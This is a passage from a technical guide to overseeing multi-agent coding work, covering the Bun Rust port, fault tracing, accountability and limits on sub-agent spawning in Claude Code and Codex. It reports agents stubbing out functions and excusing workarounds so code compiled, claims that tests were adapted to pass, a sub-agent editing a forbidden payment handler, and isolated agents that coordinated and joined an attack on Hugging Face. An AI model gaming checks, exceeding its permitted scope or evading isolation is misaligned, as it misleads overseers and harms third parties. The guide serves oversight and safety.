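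Reviewers running on the same model as the author still find mistakes that the author missed, as they did in a large Anthropic project described below. A fresh context and an instruction to look for faults therefore have some value. To measure the shared blind spot, researchers would have to give the same changes to reviewers from the author's model family and from another family.

A team can have a model from another family review risky changes, but a compiler or an existing test suite gives more independent evidence because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Tests are less independent if the model that wrote the code also writes them, since it may leave out a case it overlooked in the code.

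### How Bun checked a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising Claude agents as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May and about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. It would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, so this is an insider's account.

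The port added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, roughly a working year. Sumner instead organised the checking in stages:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both documents, and he read them himself.
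2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers didn't receive the author's reasoning.
4. Once the agents had translated everything, the compiler's roughly 16,000 errors became their next list of tasks, followed by the failing tests.

When the same problem kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, agents were getting code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to excuse workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

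The reviewers caught serious bugs in code that had compiled. In one case, the new code freed memory that a library was still using and would later have freed again. Sumner checked a sample of the reviewers' work and read much of the code alongside the original, but he doesn't claim to have read all of it.

The port also depended on existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could run against both the old version and the new one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after the tests passed on every platform and he had confirmed that they were actually running. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, names a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well as conditions for repeating this. The rate-limiting job has no existing tests like these, because the service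 has never had a limiter whose behaviour the new one must match.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of adapting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't rule out that some were edited.

### What got past the reviewers

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, for example, a check could contain a step that the program needed. Rust leaves the similar-looking check out of release builds, so those builds skipped the step, while test versions still worked.

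In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Two reviewers had checked every line, yet the value stayed in. The same-family objection might explain this, but the reviewers may also have trusted the comment.

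The team kept testing after the merge. It ran 11 rounds of AI security review and continuously fed generated input to Bun's parsers, which had led to about 15 pull requests by July. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. Prisma, a hosting company, put the Rust version into production after testing it on failures Prisma had seen with the old one. The first stable release came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Later versions fixed hundreds more issues, including 166 in the October release (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*), but these totals don't show how many of the issues the port caused.

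By August, Bun seemed to have a review problem of its own. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. The project's main bot had made about 15,800 commits in one month, and Sumner had made 790. Piirainen is a frustrated user, and an open pull request isn't necessarily waiting for a reviewer. But he also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

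### Records for tracing a fault

Suppose refunds start failing with status 429 three months after the rate-limiting job. The developer finds a limiter call in a payment handler and wants to know how it got there. These records would help:

| Record | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|
| Task message | Whether the sub-agent received the rule about payments |
| Tool calls and their results | What the sub-agent read, changed and ran |
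| Approvals | Who or what allowed the edit, and for which agent |
| Report | Whether the sub-agent disclosed the edit |
| Commit authorship | Which agent wrote the line and who merged it |

The right fix depends on what the developer finds. If the task message left out the rule, the coordinating agent made the mistake, and a deny rule would prevent a repeat. If the sub-agent received the rule and ignored it, a better message won't be enough. If the report listed the file and nobody reacted, the review failed.

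In practice, Claude Code's 30-day default for keeping transcripts may leave the developer with nothing but the Git history. That may not help much, because agents often commit under the developer's name and merging can combine several agents' commits into one. The team can keep the transcripts longer, as long as it protects any passwords in them, and add the important details to the commit message:

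```
Add check_limit() to 19 handlers

Written-by: handler sub-agent, session 7c41
Task-message: records/rate-limit/handlers.md
Reviewed-by-agent: review sub-agent, session 92be
Merged-by: the developer's name
```

The Bun port used a simple version of this. In the examples Sumner shows, the first line of the commit message marks the fix as coming from a review.

Thoughtworks recommends that each pull request include a short summary that states the purpose of the change, links each requirement to a test and its result, and describes the risk. The summary also helps colleagues who can't see the original conversation. But a summary written by an agent needs checking like any other report.

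### Who is responsible

A chain of agents makes it hard to say who decided to change the payment handler. The developer had prohibited the change, but the coordinating agent left that out of the task message, and the sub-agent did what the message asked. The reviewer agent looked only for bugs, and the colleague who approved the change relied on that review. Nobody decided to break the rule, and each can point to someone else's part in it.

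Agents can't take responsibility the way a colleague can. A sub-agent may no longer be running when a fault appears, and it can't lose its job or compensate a customer. Even if a team is right that an agent caused the failure, someone still has to fix the problem and explain it to the people affected.

The merge is a good point to make a named person answerable for a change. It is the last step before the change joins the shared code, Git or the hosting service can record who performed it, and that person can refuse to merge. Someone who will have to explain a failure also has a reason to ask for a smaller change or better evidence. Sumner merged the Bun port himself and later published a list of its known faults.

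Putting a person's name on the merge may only provide someone to blame. A person who receives 12 changes an hour can't examine them all, and if managers have set a target for merged pull requests, refusing one may count against them. That person is then responsible for changes they have little control over. The managers who set the pace should answer for that, just as a tool's maker should answer if its harness fails to apply a deny rule.

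A named person therefore needs enough time to review and the authority to say no. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can merge without human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. For a low-risk change, the named person might answer for the choice of automated checks without having read every line. Changes to payments, access rights or stored data deserve a closer reading.

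The people who rely on code still bear its risks, even after someone has carefully approved it. Liu (2026) points out that when Bun was young, Sumner was mostly taking risks for himself, but now every engineer who runs it in production shares them, as do their users. Liu also argues that code nobody on the team has fully read remains a black box to its maintainers, however many tests it passes. In the rate-limiting job, the developer would answer for the merge, but any failed refunds would affect customers.

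## Limits on spawning, spending and running time

The developer who answers for the merge usually pays for the agents too, and delegation can multiply the bill within minutes. Suppose the coordinating agent starts five sub-agents, each of them starts five more, and each of those does the same. Three layers then hold:

5 + 25 + 125 = 155

Four fifths of these sub-agents are in the third layer. Without that layer there would be 30. If each agent started three others instead of five, there would be 39 across all three layers. The endpoint survey priced earlier cost about $0.49, excluding output. At that rate, five sub-agents would cost about $2.50 and 155 about $76.

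Such a tree can grow without anyone planning it if each agent copies an instruction to split work among five sub-agents into its own task messages. In June 2026 OpenAI warned Codex users that a higher depth limit can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out. A single layer can also grow too large, as when Anthropic's early research agents started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

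### What each cap stops

| Cap on | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | Sub-agents delegating to ever deeper layers | One agent starts hundreds of sub-agents itself |
| Sub-agents running at once | A burst that overloads the computer or the provider's rate limit | New sub-agents keep replacing finished ones |
| Total number started | Endless replacement | A few sub-agents work for hours |
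| Turns per sub-agent | One sub-agent repeating a failing step | Many sub-agents each use their full allowance |
| Tokens or money for the whole job | Overspending, whatever the cause | A cheap action, such as a push, does damage |
| Time | A hung command or an endless wait | Many agents spend a lot before the deadline |

A cap on how many sub-agents run at once does not limit how many run in total or what they cost. If 20 run at a time and each takes six minutes, an agent that keeps replacing them runs 200 an hour, or 1,600 in an eight-hour night. At $0.49 each, those 1,600 cost $784.

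Spending a lot doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, since the $1,201 team in Lyu and colleagues' study beat the single agent. A budget therefore has to reflect what the result is worth to the developer, which the harness can't calculate.

### Claude Code's limits

In November 2026, Anthropic documented default limits of three layers of sub-agents and 20 running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. At the third layer, Claude Code withholds the Agent tool, so a sub-agent there has to do the work itself. A fork keeps the tool in its list but gets an error when it tries to use it.

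When 20 sub-agents are running, starting another fails with an error message that includes an instruction to the model not to retry. The tree of 155 would reach this limit with five sub-agents in the first layer and 15 in the second, if all of them were still running. It could keep growing as they finished.

Several kinds of agent are exempt from the limit of 20:

- Claude Code doesn't enforce it in sessions that use ultracode, an effort setting. A commenter in mohsen1's Hacker News thread describes ultracode as a script, written by the main model, that calls many sub-agents.
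- A fork that the developer starts with `/subtask` takes up a slot, but the limit never blocks it.
- A resumed sub-agent also takes up a slot without a check, so resuming can push the number above 20.
- Workflow agents and the teammates in a peer team have separate limits.

A developer can change both limits. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` to 1 turns nesting off, and `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS` accepts any positive whole number.

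The developer can also set a turn limit, `maxTurns`, in a sub-agent's definition. When a sub-agent reaches this limit and returns partial output, the coordinating agent can resume it, so the limit ends the work only if the coordinating agent decides not to resume.

Claude Code has no cap on the total number of sub-agents, but a developer could add one with a hook in the settings that counts calls to the Agent tool and blocks any after the fifth. Several agents may call the tool at once, so the script needs to handle simultaneous updates to its count. Resuming a sub-agent uses a different tool, SendMessage, which the hook would have to cover separately.

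### Permission to delegate in Codex

Codex was stricter in June 2026, when it allowed one layer of sub-agents and six open agent threads (running conversations) by default and started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI also let Codex delegate when a skill or the project's AGENTS.md, an instruction file like CLAUDE.md, called for it. Permission to delegate may therefore come from a colleague who wrote the file months ago. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted counterpart to Codex, a model on the Ultra setting can delegate without being asked.

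The September settings still include a cap on open sub-agent threads but no longer list a depth limit. The cap excludes the main thread, and Codex chooses a default if the developer doesn't set one. Setting `agents.enabled` to false turns delegation off.

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, a program that controls Codex can switch between delegation on request and proactive delegation for each turn. If the program omits the setting in a later turn, Codex keeps the current value, so a developer who wants proactive delegation for only one turn must switch it off afterwards.

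Asking the user before delegating does more to prevent surprises than to limit the number of sub-agents. A developer who says "use sub-agents for this" has agreed to delegation, but probably hasn't considered whether that means three sub-agents or thirty. Some users set tighter limits. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user allows two sub-agents at once, forbids them to use Ultra, and forbids further delegation unless the user asks for it. By default, these sub-agents also start without any of the parent's conversation.

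A cap can also block legitimate work. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a user reports that after about 1,400 turns in 30 hours, Codex refused to start a third sub-agent, although the usual limit was six. Waiting 12 hours didn't help, but restarting the editor and opening a new session did. Codex's cap counts open threads, so finished threads that were still open may have filled the other slots.

### A budget shared by all agents

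If each of 155 sub-agents may use 100,000 tokens, the whole job may use 15.5 million. With a shared budget, the total limit doesn't grow with the number of sub-agents. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, defined a shared budget for Codex that covers every agent thread in a run. In September, OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of its sample configuration, still described this budget as under development and off by default.

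The budget counts weighted tokens:

use = w_s × (tokens the model writes) + w_p × (input tokens it processes)

Suppose a call processes 50,000 tokens of new input and writes 2,000. With the weights in rka-oai's example, 0.1 for input and 1.0 for writing, the call uses 7,000 tokens of the budget, so a limit of 100,000 allows 14 such calls. With the default weights, both 1.0, it uses 52,000, and the second call exceeds the limit. A developer who copies the limit without the weights would therefore get far fewer calls.

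Agents can also exceed the limit. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, Codex charges the budget when a response is complete, and agents in the middle of a response finish it before they stop. If the main agent and six sub-agents are each writing up to 8,000 tokens, they could overshoot by up to 56,000. Vaughan suggests adding such a margin to the expected total when choosing the limit, so that the job can finish. A developer with a fixed sum to spend should instead subtract the margin from that sum.

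Codex also tells the model at intervals how much of the budget is left. This could help an agent finish its current file instead of starting another, but the reminder is only text, so the agent may ignore it.

### What keeps running after a stop

If the developer notices an edit in the payments directory and stops the coordinating agent, the agents below it may keep running. Neither company specifies in its guide to sub-agents whether stopping the coordinating agent also stops them, and in some non-interactive Claude Code sessions a nested sub-agent can outlast the one that started it.

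In Claude Code, the developer can stop a single sub-agent by selecting it and pressing `x`. If the coordinating agent then messages that sub-agent, the harness blocks the message and reports that the sub-agent was cancelled. Once the developer has resumed the sub-agent, the coordinating agent can resume it again. If the coordinating agent stopped the sub-agent itself, a message is enough to restart it. Anthropic describes the block as applying to one particular sub-agent, so it wouldn't prevent the coordinating agent from giving the same task to a new one.

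Codex users can ask the agent to stop a sub-agent, but this works only if the agent interprets the request correctly and carries it out. In September, the editor extension also had a panel for stopping all running sub-agents, while the ChatGPT Work sidebar had no control for stopping an individual sub-agent.

Background shell commands are a separate problem, because a test server or a script that edits files may still be running when every agent looks idle.

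A developer can test in a few minutes whether stopping the coordinating agent also stops the work it started. The developer has a sub-agent start a nested sub-agent, which runs a harmless command that adds the current time to a file every five seconds. The developer then stops the coordinating agent and watches the file. If the file keeps growing, the command is still running, and stopping the job takes more than one step.

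Stopping also leaves work unfinished. If the writer has changed 11 of the 19 handlers, only some endpoints enforce the cap. A commit before each part lets the developer return to a known state, and a worktree keeps the unfinished edits out of the main checkout. Git can't undo a sent email, a change to a database or a request to another company's service.

### Retries that repeat an action

An agent that gets no answer can't tell whether an action failed or only the confirmation was lost. Suppose a sub-agent adds the limiter call to a handler, but a server error ends its run before it reports. The coordinating agent starts a new sub-agent with the same task message. If the new one doesn't notice the existing call, it adds a second. Every request to that endpoint then counts twice, so a client with a cap of 100 requests gets only 50.

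The task message can avoid this by describing the desired state. "Make sure each handler calls check_limit() exactly once" is safe to repeat, while "add a call to check_limit()" isn't. For actions on outside services, the program can send a unique key with each request, which lets services that support such keys ignore repeats.

Resuming an interrupted sub-agent is usually safer than starting a new one, because its history shows what it has already done. But that history may be incomplete. Before version 2.1.304, a Claude Code sub-agent that received a message right after finishing could lose the record of its most recent work. By default, Codex records an interruption in a message that the model can read, which indicates that the last step may be unfinished. Checking the files or the outside service before repeating a step is more reliable than relying on the history or the interruption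 message.

Retries multiply across layers too. If agents at each of three layers make up to three attempts at the work they delegate, the task at the bottom can run 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. Allowing retries at only one layer would limit it to three runs.

### Deciding each step or fixing the plan in code

When a model decides each spawn, nobody knows in advance how many sub-agents it will start. In a workflow, a script decides, and the developer can often work out the maximum by reading it. For example, a loop that starts one sub-agent for each of 19 handlers, with one retry each, can start at most 38. The developer can also check before the run that the script never passes the payments directory to a sub-agent, and can add a check after each step.

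A script can still run forever if it repeats a step until the tests pass and one test can never pass, so the loop needs a maximum number of rounds. The sub-agents in the loop can also make bad decisions, and they may start sub-agents of their own unless the script or the harness prevents it.

A fixed plan is less flexible. Suppose the survey finds an endpoint that accepts requests without an API key. A coordinating agent can notice that this changes the design and ask the developer, whereas a script written to handle only a list of files will send the endpoint to the next sub-agent as usual. The script's author can add a branch for this case, but has to think of it first. ClickHouse's *Subagents*, a guide to an agent builder, recommends a chain of agents in fixed order when the route is known and sub-agents when it isn't.

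ClickHouse's limits include a maximum depth of five, ten listed sub-agents per parent and 50 different sub-agents per run. These restrict which sub-agents a run can load, but it isn't clear whether they restrict how often it can call each one. The product also skips a listed sub-agent without an error if someone has deleted it, so a job whose reviewer had been deleted would go ahead without a review.

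In June, Codex had an experimental tool for repetitive work that started one sub-agent for each row of a table, so the number of agents was fixed in advance. Each sub-agent had a default time limit of 30 minutes, and the tool marked a row as an error if its sub-agent ended without reporting. These marks made it easy to rerun only the failed rows, although their sub-agents might already have changed something.

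Many jobs can combine the two approaches, with a script that fixes the stages and maximum numbers while the model decides how to do the work within each stage. The Bun port worked roughly this way on a much larger scale.

### Testing the separation between agents

Limits on spawning rest on the assumption that agents work together only through the harness, but an incident in July 2026 showed that this can be wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents as separate runs in a security test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates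 AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

No coordinating agent had delegated this work. One of the agents later began coordinating and assigned tasks to hundreds of others, some of which passed work on to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. These agents were already running, so a cap on starting new ones would not have prevented the cooperation.

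The rate-limiting job carries much less risk, but its sub-agents may also share more than the developer realises, such as a temporary folder or a test database. The developer can check by having one sub-agent leave a harmless marker in each place it can write to, then seeing whether another sub-agent can find them.

### A bounded design for the rate-limiting job

This design uses three sub-agents: a survey sub-agent that lists the endpoints, a writer that makes all the edits in stages, and a reviewer that starts with an empty context. The permission rules, file lists and task messages described earlier still apply. The amounts are invented. A team could start with about twice what similar jobs have needed.

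| Limit | Value | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start sub-agents | Only the coordinating agent | A depth limit of 1 |
| Permitted types | Survey, writer, reviewer | A list in the coordinating agent's definition |
| Running at once | 2 | The concurrency setting, with ultracode off |
| Total started | 5, including two replacements | A hook on the Agent tool |
| Turns | 60 per run | Each sub-agent's definition |
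| Money | $10 | A script outside the session that tracks usage |
| Time | 60 minutes | The same script |

Claude Code enforces the list of permitted sub-agent types because the list belongs to the coordinating agent and the developer starts the session with `--agent`. Two sub-agents at a time are enough because only the survey runs alongside the writer. When spending reaches $8, the coordinating agent should start nothing new and ask for reports, which leaves $2 for responses already under way.

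These events halt the work:

- Git shows a changed file in the payments directory or outside the agreed list.
- An agent tries to push. The deny rule should block the attempt, but the attempt itself suggests that the prohibition got lost somewhere.
- The same test still fails after three attempts to fix it.
- A sub-agent reaches its turn limit for the second time.
- The job reaches its limit on money or time.

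After a halt, the script ends the session and looks for leftover processes. It leaves the files as they are, because automatic cleanup could destroy work or the evidence of what went wrong. The developer gets each sub-agent's last report and a list of the changed files, then decides whether to continue from there or go back to the last commit.

Some decisions return to the developer even when nothing has gone wrong:

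- how to count requests at an endpoint that has no API key
- whether the four payment endpoints can remain without a limiter
- whether an agent may change a file outside the list
- whether the job is worth more money or time
- whether to merge the result, and when to push it

If the job runs overnight, nobody will answer these questions until morning. The coordinating agent can finish the handlers that don't depend on an answer, write down the open questions and end the run.
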